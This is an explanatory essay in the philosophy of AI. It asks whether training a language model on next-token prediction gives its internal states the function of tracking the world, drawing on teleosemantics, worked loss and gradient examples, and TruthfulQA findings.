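# Does training on next-token prediction alone give a language model's internal states the function of tracking the world?

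## What does it mean for a state inside a language model to have a function?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. While it processes a sentence about Warsaw, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a pattern or direction in those numbers is an internal state of the model. Engineers and philosophers often describe such states as representations, with one state standing for the city and another for its being a capital. It is unclear whether that description is literally true and, if it is, whether the first state stands for the city or only for the word "Warsaw" and the words that tend to surround it.

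Teleosemantics is an influential family of theories on which a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about. An item's function is what it is supposed to do, not just what it happens to do, and on most versions of the theory, functions come from a history of selection. Developers train a language model by adjusting it until it predicts an enormous body of text well. If this adjustment is a kind of selection, it may give functions to the model's internal states. Philosophers disagree about whether those functions would be to track things like cities, dates and positions on a game board, or only to track which words go with which.

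### Functions that come from selection

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function, even though doctors find the noise useful. The selected-effects theory, the dominant account of function in the philosophy of biology, explains this difference by history. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. The noise was a by-product that didn't help them do so. On this theory, an item's function is the past effect that explains why selection kept or copied items of its kind.

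The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an influential definition by Karen Neander. An organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that made the organism's ancestors fitter and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that type of organ. Because a function depends on past effects, an organ can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it counts as defective. A function also need not be performed often. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all die without doing so.

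A rival notion, associated with Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. Critics object that this leaves too little room for malfunction. They argue that if a part's functions are among the things it is disposed to do, a part that loses the disposition also loses the function, so it doesn't count as malfunctioning.

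Papineau and Fred Dretske hold that learning within a single life can confer functions, as natural selection does over many generations. Justin Garson also counts cases in which some items last and others do not, even if none of them reproduce. Without a broader notion of selection, the theory would be of little use for understanding machines. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the broader notion to artificial systems and holds that a system can come to have states with content if it learns from feedback and settles into stable patterns of success and failure. Some versions of the theory also tie functions to recent selection, to explain why a penguin's flippers are not for flying even though they descend from forelimbs that were. Training a language model in several stages raises the similar question of whether a later stage can add to or replace the functions that an earlier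 one conferred.

### Why correlation cannot explain mistakes

One thing carries information about another, in the sense used here, when the two reliably go together, usually because one causes the other. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. But a state does not necessarily represent everything it correlates with or everything that causes it.

This simple theory leaves no room for error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cats normally cause a certain belief in Joan, but on one occasion a small fox causes it. Joan has surely mistaken the fox for a cat. But if the belief means whatever causes it, it means "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The same reasoning would make any other apparent mistake correct. Dretske's stricter notion of information has the same consequence by definition. On his account, a state of type R indicates a condition C only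 if C in fact obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one (against suitable background conditions). A state therefore cannot indicate C when C is absent. Yet a belief, a map or a sentence can be false, and most philosophers think that a state that could not misrepresent would not represent at all.

Functions make room for error because an item can fail to do what it is supposed to do. The standard example is a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt. The frog's visual system enters a certain state when something small, dark and moving crosses its field of view, and that state makes the tongue shoot out. Frogs still have this mechanism because it led their ancestors to a meal often enough. Both flies and dirt cause the state, so correlation alone doesn't distinguish them. The mechanism's history does, because catching flies, unlike catching dirt, helps explain why the mechanism exists. According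 to Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, we are entitled to say that the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly because it has the function of catching flies.

Theorists do not quite agree even on this case. Ruth Millikan asks what must be present for the tongue-darting mechanism to do its job, and concludes that the state means something like "frog food here". Neander asks what the visual system can respond to. Because it is not sensitive to nutritional value, selection cannot have favoured such a sensitivity, so she thinks the state means "something small, dark and moving here". On her view, a frog that snaps at a moving speck makes no visual error, but a frog with brain damage that lunges at an experimenter's hand does. The same evolutionary history therefore supports two accounts of the state's function, one based on the cue that reaches the animal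 and the other on what that cue usually indicates. Language models present a very similar choice, with words as the cue.

### Two conditions for content

The fullest application of these ideas to language models is *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière. They first circulated the paper in April 2023, had revised it heavily by June 2025, and published the final text in February 2026. Its title adapts the "symbol grounding problem" that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined a learner that knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary to learn from. It could look up one string of characters after another without ever finding out what any of them refers to. Harnad worried that the symbols in a computer likewise have meaning only because people interpret them. The same worry applies to language models, although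 they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensory images and the common ground that two speakers establish in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the tie between a representation and the thing it is about, bears on Harnad's problem. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026), regards the problem as still unsolved but accepts that this is the relevant sense. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), a system's internal states achieve referential grounding when they meet two conditions from the teleosemantic literature:

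1. They stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world. Put simply, a state must carry information about the thing it represents.
2. They have a history of selection that has given them the function of carrying this information. Selection must have kept the state because it carried the information, and not for some other reason.

The 2025 text also stresses that a state counts as a representation only if something further along in the system uses it because of the information it carries. Every effect carries information about its cause, so if carrying information were enough, representations would be everywhere and would explain nothing.

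A state can meet these conditions even if the system has no understanding or consciousness. On this account, cells in the mammalian visual cortex represent edges, though a single cell understands nothing about edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly decline to claim that language models understand language, know what they mean or have mental properties of any kind. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they add that having content does not imply consciousness either.

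### Why the first condition is easy to meet

A text-only model has never seen a city, but the people who wrote its training text have, or have read others who had. Because people describe what they see, remember and want, the world leaves what Coelho Mollo and Millière call an "imprint" on language. Some of this imprint is in the order of words, since people tend to recount events in the order they happened. The model is connected to the world through other people, but much of human knowledge also depends on other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but they can still have thoughts about it.

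Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or invented, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a problem for Dretske's standard, which requires a sign to make the condition certain. It is less of a problem for weaker accounts, on which a state carries information about a condition if it makes the condition more probable. The regularities in a large body of text can also carry information about lasting facts, such as which cities are near each other, even if single words are poor evidence of what is in front of the writer.

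Researchers can read such facts off a model's activations using probes, which are small separate classifiers that take the activations as input and learn to predict some property from them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes work in which probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a text-trained model. Such results are good evidence that the first condition holds, but they don't show that the second does. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model may not use the information that a researcher can decode from its states.

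The statistics of text partly mirror the world, so a state that correlates with where cities are will usually also correlate with how people write about cities. Williams warns that the first correlation may be a side effect of the second. Both correlations are real, and both meet the first condition. The state's function depends on which of them explains why training kept the state, so the dispute is about the second condition.

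A function is world-involving if whether a system fulfils it depends on the world outside text, and text-directed if that depends only on which words occur with which. Williams illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. A model completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear of it at first and most go on writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model. Its answer is now wrong if its function is to name the capital, but as good as before if its function is to give the most likely next word.

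### What the training rewards

Nearly all current language models begin with pretraining. Software cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives the tokens up to some point in a document. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The training procedure then compares this with the token that actually came next. Its measure of error, the loss, is the average over all N positions in the text of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

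L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the expression after the bar stands for all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 at that position. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes are costly. An algorithm known as gradient descent then changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it turns input into activations, by small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The result of pretraining alone is a base model. (It is a matter of dispute whether such steps amount to selection in the sense that gives hearts their function.)

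The formula refers only to tokens. When the training text contains a falsehood, the model lowers its loss by giving the false words a high probability, and as Williams observes, nothing in the procedure registers that they are false. But which tokens appear in the text depends partly on what the writers saw and knew. Everyone in the debate accepts both facts, but they disagree about which one matters to the function of a state inside the model.

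Most models that the public uses go through further stages of training, known together as post-training. In one of these, preference fine-tuning, people compare the model's answers, and training then makes the answers they prefer more probable and the ones they reject less probable. If they judge answers by factual accuracy, what the training favours depends at least partly on what is true.

### Proximate and ultimate functions

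Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a language model's immediate task, its proximate function, is to predict the next token, and that this function is directed at text. They distinguish it from ultimate functions, the further ends that a model serves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately or solving a practical problem. An ultimate function can involve the world even though the proximate function does not.

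Biological functions are layered in the same way. Papineau calls pumping the specific function of the heart because it is the most immediate effect that the heart is supposed to have. The heart's further functions are to circulate oxygen and thereby keep the animal alive. If no oxygen circulates because the lungs have failed, a heart that pumps has still performed its specific function.

The distinction can apply to language models in two ways. In a chatbot that has had preference fine-tuning, predicting tokens may be the means and giving a true answer the end. In a base model, tracking the world could be the means and prediction the end. Williams, for example, imagines a model that uses the actual pairing of countries and capitals to work out what a given writer would put next, and departs from the facts if the context suggests that the writer is bad at geography. Coelho Mollo and Millière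 speak of ultimate functions in both cases, but the second does not require the model as a whole to have any function beyond predicting text. A state inside such a model might still have the function of tracking capitals, just as the heart has the function of pumping blood within a body whose workings as a whole contribute to survival.

Whether any state has this function is partly an empirical question. A model could also go straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" because the two words often occur together, with no intermediate step that is supposed to match the political facts. The task is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the task alone which mechanism training has produced.

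### The positions

The main positions in the literature are these. Some of them are compatible, and a few authors hold more than one.

- Prediction gives only text-directed functions. Patrick Butlin took this view in 2021 and has since modified it. Grindrod defends it, on the ground that a model could learn to predict a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing.
- Prediction gives world-involving functions in some domains. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold this tentatively, and think it most plausible for subjects with strict formal rules, such as board games, where a state that tracks the board helps to predict the next move.
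- Prediction gives world-involving functions widely. Goldstein and Levinstein come closest to this. They argue that lowering the loss is enough like natural selection to satisfy teleosemantic theories, and that a model may represent the world as a means to predicting the next word.
- Fine-tuning is needed, because only there do truth and helpfulness themselves shape the model. Williams accepts this for the task of the model as a whole, while leaving open that a base model's inner workings might track the world as a means to prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard fine-tuning as their most straightforward case without holding that it is always necessary.
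- Fine-tuning adds nothing essential. Grindrod finds it odd that so marginal a procedure should make the difference between having content and lacking it. Someone who thinks that prediction already supplies the functions could agree with the conclusion for the opposite reason.
- Training history is the wrong place to look. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, the functions that matter come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever task its developers trained it on, and a state inside it has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to those answers.

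## Can training by gradient descent give internal states functions at all?

Most parties to this dispute assume that training confers functions of some kind, and argue only about which. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the premise that training is "a form of selection – through learning", but concede that it is "less clear" whether language models undergo the kind of selection that theories of content require. They suggest that the models undergo it at least as much as other human artefacts do, because people make so many choices in designing and building them. If gradient descent cannot confer functions, both sides are wrong, because pretraining then gives a model's states neither the function of tracking the world nor the function of tracking text.

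### One step of training

Suppose a model has received the words "the capital city of Poland is". To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that it has a vocabulary of only three tokens, and that it gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, "Kraków" 0.3 and "Gdańsk" 0.2. The next token in the document is "Warsaw", so the loss at this position is about 0.7. The training software now works backwards through the network and calculates, for each weight w, how fast the loss would change if that weight grew a little. This rate is the derivative ∂L/∂w. Every weight then moves in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its derivative:

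w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The more a weight affects the loss, the more it moves, and a weight with no effect doesn't change.

For the last layer, the change is easy to work out by hand. The model multiplies each activation by the weight that connects it to a given token, adds up the results to get a score for that token, and converts the scores into probabilities. For one of these connecting weights, the rule comes to:

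change in weight = η × (target − probability) × activation

The target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others, so the middle term is +0.5 for "Warsaw", −0.3 for "Kraków" and −0.2 for "Gdańsk". If an internal pattern is active with a strength of 2, and its weights are 0.4 to "Warsaw", 0.1 to "Kraków" and 0 to "Gdańsk", then with a learning rate of 0.1 its weight to "Warsaw" rises to 0.5 and its weight to "Kraków" falls to 0.04. A pattern that was inactive on this sentence keeps the same outgoing weights.

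The software also calculates whether the model would have done better if the pattern had been stronger. It multiplies the middle term for each token by the pattern's old weight to that token, then adds the results: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.17. The sum is positive, so the weights in earlier layers shift to make this pattern stronger on similar text. A pattern that favoured "Kraków" would get a negative sum, and the earlier weights would shift to weaken it. Real training averages over many positions at once and usually rescales the steps, but the principle is the same.

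Training therefore strengthens a pattern because of how the pattern affected the model's predictions. A selected-effects theory requires this kind of explanation, in which something exists now partly because of an effect it had earlier. But some weights stay close to their random starting values because little depends on them, and others shift as a side effect of changes elsewhere. The explanation doesn't cover these features, so on a selected-effects theory they have no function, just as the thump of the heart has none.

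### One network and no offspring

Natural selection looks rather different from gradient descent. In Justin Garson's example, zebras' stripes deter biting flies, and zebras have stripes because striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones. That history involves many animals that differed from one another and reproduced, whereas a training run involves a single network that doesn't compete with others or reproduce. Developers do copy the finished model onto many machines, but each copy includes the whole model, so the copying doesn't favour one internal state over another.

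Gradient descent also differs from the zebra case because its rivals are hypothetical, whereas stripeless zebras existed and flies bit them. When the software calculates a derivative, it works out how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different, but no network with that different weight ever makes a prediction. The pattern's own contribution is still real, because the change in the rule above depends on how active the pattern actually was and how wrong the prediction actually was. The lack of actual rivals might suggest that nothing has been selected, but it is not obvious why a function should require an actual loser as long as the winner's effects explain why it stayed.

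Gradient descent has one advantage over natural selection as a source of functions, because a network's history of updates explains why that particular network has its patterns. Garson, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, suspects that natural selection explains only how common stripes are among zebras. A particular zebra has stripes because of its genes and development.

The traditional selected-effects theory nevertheless excludes gradient descent, because it gives functions directly only to things that reproduce or get copied. That criterion is doubtful. Garson cites Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, although a crystal that fails to split in two is not malfunctioning. He also cites Kenneth Schaffner's imaginary machine, which duplicates any ball bearing that falls into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they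 come to outnumber rough ones, but it would be odd to say that their smoothness has a function. If copying is not sufficient for functions, perhaps it is not necessary either.

It matters less that people set up the training for their own purposes. Teleosemantics is an attempt to explain content without presupposing it, so it cannot let functions depend on what anyone currently thinks or wants. But as Garson notes, a selection process can include minds without making the resulting functions depend on minds in this way. For instance, sexual selection often works through animals' preferences, but a trait's function still depends on what past selection favoured.

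### Theories on which learning is enough

Dretske held that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating something. Suppose a state in an animal's brain is active when food is behind a door, and pushing the door at those moments gets the animal fed. Conditioning then makes the state a cause of pushing because the state indicates that food is there, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating this.

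The rule for the last layer has much the same effect. When a pattern is active, its weight to "Warsaw" grows if "Warsaw" comes next and shrinks if another token does. If the pattern had no connection with which token came next, the increases and decreases would roughly cancel. The weight grows because the pattern is a sign of something, which is what Dretske's account requires. An important difference is that the animal acts and gets something it needs, while the model receives the right answer whatever it predicts and has no needs that a low loss would satisfy. This is a problem only if recruitment has to work through reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske's later work allowed for instrumental conditioning "or other forms of learning", which seems to leave room for a process that corrects errors directly.

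Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of copying. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means some things last longer than others because of what they do. Neurons don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of their size, shape or connections. Garson also counts trial-and-error learning. An infant may discover that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and that way of crying then replaces the alternatives.

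A network has as many weights at the end of training as at the start, so the weights themselves don't outlast one another. The patterns that they produce do, since some grow stronger and others fade, much like the infant's habits. Many developers also use a technique called weight decay, which makes the comparison closer still. At every step the software shrinks each weight slightly towards zero, in addition to the usual correction:

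w ← w − η (∂L/∂w + λw)

The number λ sets the strength of the decay. Once training has settled, the two terms in the bracket balance on average, and a weight stays away from zero only if the loss would rise without it. This is similar to how selection preserves a trait that has already spread through a species by weeding out harmful mutations.

Garson's definition also requires a population, a requirement he added to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away sooner than hard ones, so hardness explains why the remaining rocks are still there, but nobody thinks the function of a rock's hardness is to withstand erosion. Garson proposed that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, which excludes the rocks because one rock's erosion makes no difference to the next rock's.

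Patterns in a network clearly affect one another. The term (target − probability) is the same for every pattern that feeds into a given token. Once one pattern has raised the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.5 to 0.99, that term falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and training strengthens a second, equally useful pattern only a fiftieth as much. A pattern that works well therefore reduces how much training strengthens the others. But critics have pointed out that rocks can affect one another too. Peter Schulte's rocks smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon Conley's grind against one another in a tumbler. Garson still denies that rocks have functions, because biologists never treat a rock as having failed to do what it should, but he accepts that Schulte's objection calls for a substantial change to the theory.

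So competition among a network's patterns does not alone show that they have functions. Training, unlike the tumbler, keeps a pattern because of what it contributes to the output of a larger system, whose other parts use it. It is harder to dismiss the difficulty of identifying the members of the population. Neurons and zebras are already separate individuals, but a network's activations can be divided into patterns in endlessly many ways, and it is unclear which of these patterns are the members. Garson has said that populations, and therefore functions, may come in degrees. If so, the patterns in a network might have functions to a lesser degree than neurons do.

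In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Such an outcome is a function of the system if some process has stabilised it. Natural selection can do this, but so can learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism going, so the account doesn't require a population. The contents of internal states then depend on which of their correlations explain how the system achieves these outcomes.

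Gradient descent fits this account better than it fits the others. A trained model gives "Warsaw" a high probability after many differently worded prompts because feedback on its earlier predictions shaped it to do so. Natural selection acts on organisms from outside, and hearts still have functions. So the fact that separate software changes the model from outside, whereas an infant learns for itself, doesn't by itself rule out functions for the model's internal states.

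The traditional theory is therefore the only one of these that clearly rules out direct functions from gradient descent. Garson's theory probably allows them, if someone can say what the population is, and Dretske's and Shea's theories allow them more easily.

### From lasting weights to passing activations

Training preserves weights, but the states whose content is in dispute are activations, which come and go as the model processes text. Training doesn't copy activations or keep them from one step to the next, and an unfamiliar sentence may put the model into a state it has never been in before. Even Garson's theory doesn't give such a state a function directly. As Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, a thing can have a function based on retention only if it has itself been through several rounds of selection.

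Millikan proposed a solution to this problem long before language models existed. Some mechanisms have the function of producing whatever stands in a certain relation to something else. Her example is the mechanism that arranges pigment in a chameleon's skin, which is supposed to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. (Real chameleons may change colour partly to signal to one another.) When the chameleon sits on something green and brown, the mechanism is supposed to produce a green and brown pattern. Even if no chameleon has ever had exactly this pattern before, the pattern is supposed to hide the animal from predators, because the mechanism's purpose in producing patterns is to hide it. Millikan calls this a derived function.

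Roloff defines the notion more exactly. A product has an effect as its derived function if three things are true:

1. Its producer has the function of making such a product and also the function of bringing about the effect.
2. The producer brings about the effect by first making the product.
3. The producer made this particular product in at least roughly the way that it made products on the past occasions when it succeeded.

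The waggle dance of honeybees meets these conditions. Selection shaped the mechanism behind the dance to produce movements that correspond to the location of nectar, and so send other bees there. A dance about a newly found patch of flowers may have no exact precedent, but its function is still to send bees to that patch. Other mechanisms can be much more flexible. Roloff suggests that people have mechanisms for forming a concept of almost anything they come across. On this view, someone who hears about democracy for the first time can acquire a concept whose function is to gather information about democracy, even though democracy played no part in human evolution.

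The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose training has given the weights in the early layers the function of helping later layers predict the next token by producing an activation that varies with some condition. The activation these weights produce on a new sentence is then supposed to help the later layers in the same way, without needing a selection history of its own, just as a new dance is supposed to guide other bees.

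This also allows for mistakes. The third condition requires only a rough resemblance to past successes, because Millikan wanted malformed hearts to count as hearts and false beliefs as beliefs. If an odd turn of phrase makes the early layers produce the wrong activation, that activation can still have its usual function even though it fails to perform it.

Garson regards derived functions as a cumbersome addition and would prefer the core theory to cover the brain's learned structures directly. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing new, since a derived function is only the producer's function redescribed for a particular situation. Whoever is right about brains, activations are too short-lived for the core theory to cover directly, so a defender of Garson's theory needs derived functions for them. Roloff allows that derived functions can rest on retention as well as on reproduction,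 so retention and derived functions can be combined. Training retains the weights for what they do, and each activation derives its function from the weights that produced it.

A derived function has to come from a producer that has a function itself. Those who reject Garson's theory could say that the training procedure is that producer. Conley argues that a synapse can derive its function from the brain's pruning mechanism, which natural selection shaped to produce useful synapses. Gradient descent might play the same role for a model's internal states, except that its own function would come from its designers' intentions rather than from natural selection.

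None of this settles which condition the early layers are supposed to track. The bee's mechanism is supposed to match the location of nectar because its past successes depended on nectar. For a language model, the corresponding condition might be a fact about Poland or only a fact about how people write.

### Selected of, selected for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy is a closed tube with several levels, and the holes in each floor are smaller than those in the floor above. It contains balls of different sizes. Balls of the same size are the same colour, and only the smallest are green. After a good shake, the green balls are at the bottom and the rest are stuck higher up. This is selection *of* green balls, because they are the ones picked out, but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them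 through the holes. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large green one would not.

A trait's functions depend on what it was selected for. The heart was selected for pumping blood, and thumping is a side effect, so thumping is not one of its functions. Williams's worry about language models can be put in the same terms. If a state's correlation with the world is a side effect of its correlation with text, then training selected the state for tracking text, and tracking the world is not its function.

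This is less simple than the toy makes it look. A ball's colour does nothing to help it through a hole, but a state often tracks one thing by tracking another. Dretske's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is an ocean bacterium that oxygen would kill. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters takes it down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. We could say that its internal magnets indicated the oxygen's location wrongly, or that they responded correctly to the local magnetic field. Selection favoured these magnets because they pointed to safe sediment, but they did so by pointing north, so there was selection for both.

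Dretske at one point tried to resolve such cases by appealing to learning. He argued that if a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant condition, its state can't have the function of indicating some fixed list of nearer signs. Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument works. A network does something like this learning during training when it links new wordings to a state it already has, though after training it can no longer do so by changing its weights.

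A language model has contact with the world only through text, so any state in it that tracks the world does so by tracking text. Evidence that training selected a state for tracking text therefore doesn't rule out that training also selected it for tracking the world. But the comparison with the bacterium also counts against world-involving functions. The bacterium's survival depended on oxygen, and the magnetic field mattered only as a sign of it. In pretraining, the text determines the loss, and the state of the world matters only insofar as it affects which words people write. The question is whether that effect was enough for training to select some states for tracking the world, or whether training selected them only for tracking text, so that they track the world incidentally.

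## Why might predicting text give only functions about text?

The main argument against world-involving functions starts from a contrast between pretraining and the case of Dretske's bacterium. The bacterium can die even when its magnets point north, because the mud beneath it may be full of oxygen. In pretraining, once the words of the training text are fixed, no fact about Poland or anything else can raise or lower the loss.

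### Success by the text alone

The argument has three premises:

1. A state has the function of tracking a condition only if training kept the state because it tracked that condition.
2. Training keeps or changes a state only according to the state's effect on the loss.
3. With the text held fixed, conditions outside it make no difference to the loss.

If these are enough, training never keeps a state because it tracks the world, so pretraining gives states only functions about text. Pretraining does steer a model away from many falsehoods, because few writers call Kraków the capital of Poland. But as Williams argues about the model as a whole, training steers it away from the false answer because that answer is rare in text, not because it is false.

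The difference shows up when the false answer is the common one. Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in a training text, and that "Sydney" comes next in 70% of cases and "Canberra", the right answer, in 30%. (Real text is probably kinder to Canberra.) If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of p and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss at this point is:

L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

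The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, some values are:

| Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
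| 1% | 99% | 3.23 |

The average loss is over five times as high when the model is nearly certain of the truth as when it matches the text, and more than twice as high as when it is nearly certain of the falsehood. The update rule for the last layer also moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. The average target for "Canberra" is 0.3. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, the target minus the probability averages −0.69, so training weakens whatever patterns favour the right answer until the probability falls to 0.3.

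Real models use more than five words of context, so the numbers differ, but the same principle applies. Suppose a quarter of these passages come from reference works, where 96% of writers put "Canberra", and the rest come from casual posts, where only 8% do. Overall, 30% still put "Canberra". A model that can distinguish the two kinds of document can reduce its average loss from 0.61 to about 0.25. It will give the right answer a probability of 96% in an encyclopedia article, and someone who tested it only on encyclopedia articles might conclude that it was supposed to track capitals. In a casual post, it will give the right answer a probability of only 8%, which is just as good a prediction by the measure used in training.

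Sober's toy seems to favour the sceptic here. We can ask where a small red ball would have ended up, and likewise what training would produce if the text did not match the world at all. If every document named the same wrong capital for a country, training would produce a model that named it too, and the model's loss would be no higher. If flies became poisonous, by contrast, natural selection would in time favour frogs that left them alone.

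*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from similar facts. Inferentialism explains a sentence's meaning by what it follows from and what follows from it, rather than by what it represents. The paper argues that because people can alter training text however they like, nothing guarantees that a model represents the world. That is true, but selected-effects theories don't require a guarantee. If someone filled a pond with dark moving pellets tomorrow, the frog's visual system would still have the function that its actual history gave it.

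The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. That step assumes that training can keep a state for tracking a condition only if the condition affects training when the text is held fixed, which may be too strict. A trainer might teach a dog to find explosives by giving it a biscuit whenever it picks a box on a list of boxes that contain them. With the list held fixed, the contents of the boxes don't affect which choices earn a biscuit. Most of us would still say the dog had learned to detect explosives, as long as the list was accurate. If someone had listed the boxes of coffee by mistake, the dog would have learned to detect coffee.

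A sceptic can point out a real difference: the dog smells the boxes for itself, whereas a language model gets text as both its input and its target. But the example suggests that it matters how often the record differed from the world during training, and not only that it could have. Writers have rarely been wrong about the capital of Poland, while in the imagined text they are usually wrong about the capital of Australia. The sceptical argument is therefore much more convincing in the Australian case.

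### What counts as a mistake

If a base model's states have only text-directed functions, a model that completes a sentence about Australia's capital with "Sydney" states a falsehood but may still meet the standard its function sets, which is to predict the text correctly. If the text was likely to continue with "Sydney", a model that gives "Canberra" a 99% probability would badly misrepresent the text.

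This affects what we can learn from hallucination, a model's confident production of false statements. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* regards hallucination about matters of fact as consistent with the view that language models don't represent the world. It is also consistent with the opposite view, because a state can fail at its function. When a frog snaps at dirt, for example, a state with the function of tracking food has failed. A false statement from a base model could be a failure of the same kind, a successful prediction of what people write, or a poor prediction of it. To tell which, we would need to know what the state was supposed to do.

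A model often does well to predict text that is not true of the world, and nobody would call this a failure. In a detective story, the right next word may name a murderer who never existed. Even careful, truthful writers give a distorted picture of how common things are. Most sheep are white, but people write about black sheep more often because nobody needs to be told the colour of an ordinary sheep. A model that learned only how often the words go together would be right about the text but wrong about how common black sheep are.

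In *When Language Hides Causes*, Du Sordet distinguishes representing an input from representing its cause, and argues that anything that tries to recover the causes of its inputs faces certain problems. These problems are especially plain in language models, partly because of the practices that govern how people write, but Du Sordet denies that they set a limit in principle. On that view, a model might overcome the obstacles in the sheep and capitals examples, perhaps with better text, and the examples don't prove that predicting text could never lead to states about the world.

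### Common falsehoods in real models

Researchers have measured how far base models follow popular errors. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

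The 58% understates GPT-3's general accuracy, because for part of the set Lin and colleagues removed most of the questions that GPT-3 got right. The effect of size is stronger evidence, because we would expect it if better predictors of text also reproduce its errors better. OpenAI reported in 2023 that even the base version of GPT-4, a more capable model, did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5.

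These results support the claim that pretraining gives the model as a whole the task of matching text, but they are much weaker evidence about its internal states. One model might track both the truth about knuckles and what people believe about them, while another tracks only the beliefs. Both have the task of predicting what people write, so both should repeat the misconception, and we could not tell them apart by their answers alone.

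### Butlin's argument from the task

Butlin (2021) argues that a system's parts carry information because that information helps the system succeed at its task. If we know what the system is supposed to do, we can therefore work out what information it would need and make a reasonable guess about what its parts represent.

Butlin compares GPT-3, which at the time was a pure text predictor, with an imaginary medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them what to do. To find the right diagnosis, the chatbot would very probably need to build up a record of the patient, including, for example, that the patient has a red patch of skin on their calf and lives in the tropics. If this record is wrong, the diagnosis is likely to be wrong. GPT-3 seems to need only the words in front of it, their order, and enough information about the statistics and grammar of word sequences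 to continue a text in a likely way. Butlin concludes that GPT-3 can represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not skin, redness or rashes.

According to Butlin, GPT-3 has no task that depends on the state of anyone's skin. The complaint isn't that GPT-3 has never seen a rash, since the chatbot, too, would take in and produce only text. Pointing out that people also learn about many things second-hand therefore doesn't answer it.

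One objection Butlin considers is that GPT-3 knew a good deal about the world. Without being given any examples, it answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in the TriviaQA test. If it could say who was king of England immediately before John, it might represent the fact that John succeeded Richard I, or it might instead represent the fact that sentences saying so are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because GPT-3 could be expected to repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA soon confirmed this, but a model that represented both the succession and people's beliefs about it would repeat misconceptions too, so the evidence favours Butlin's explanation only slightly.

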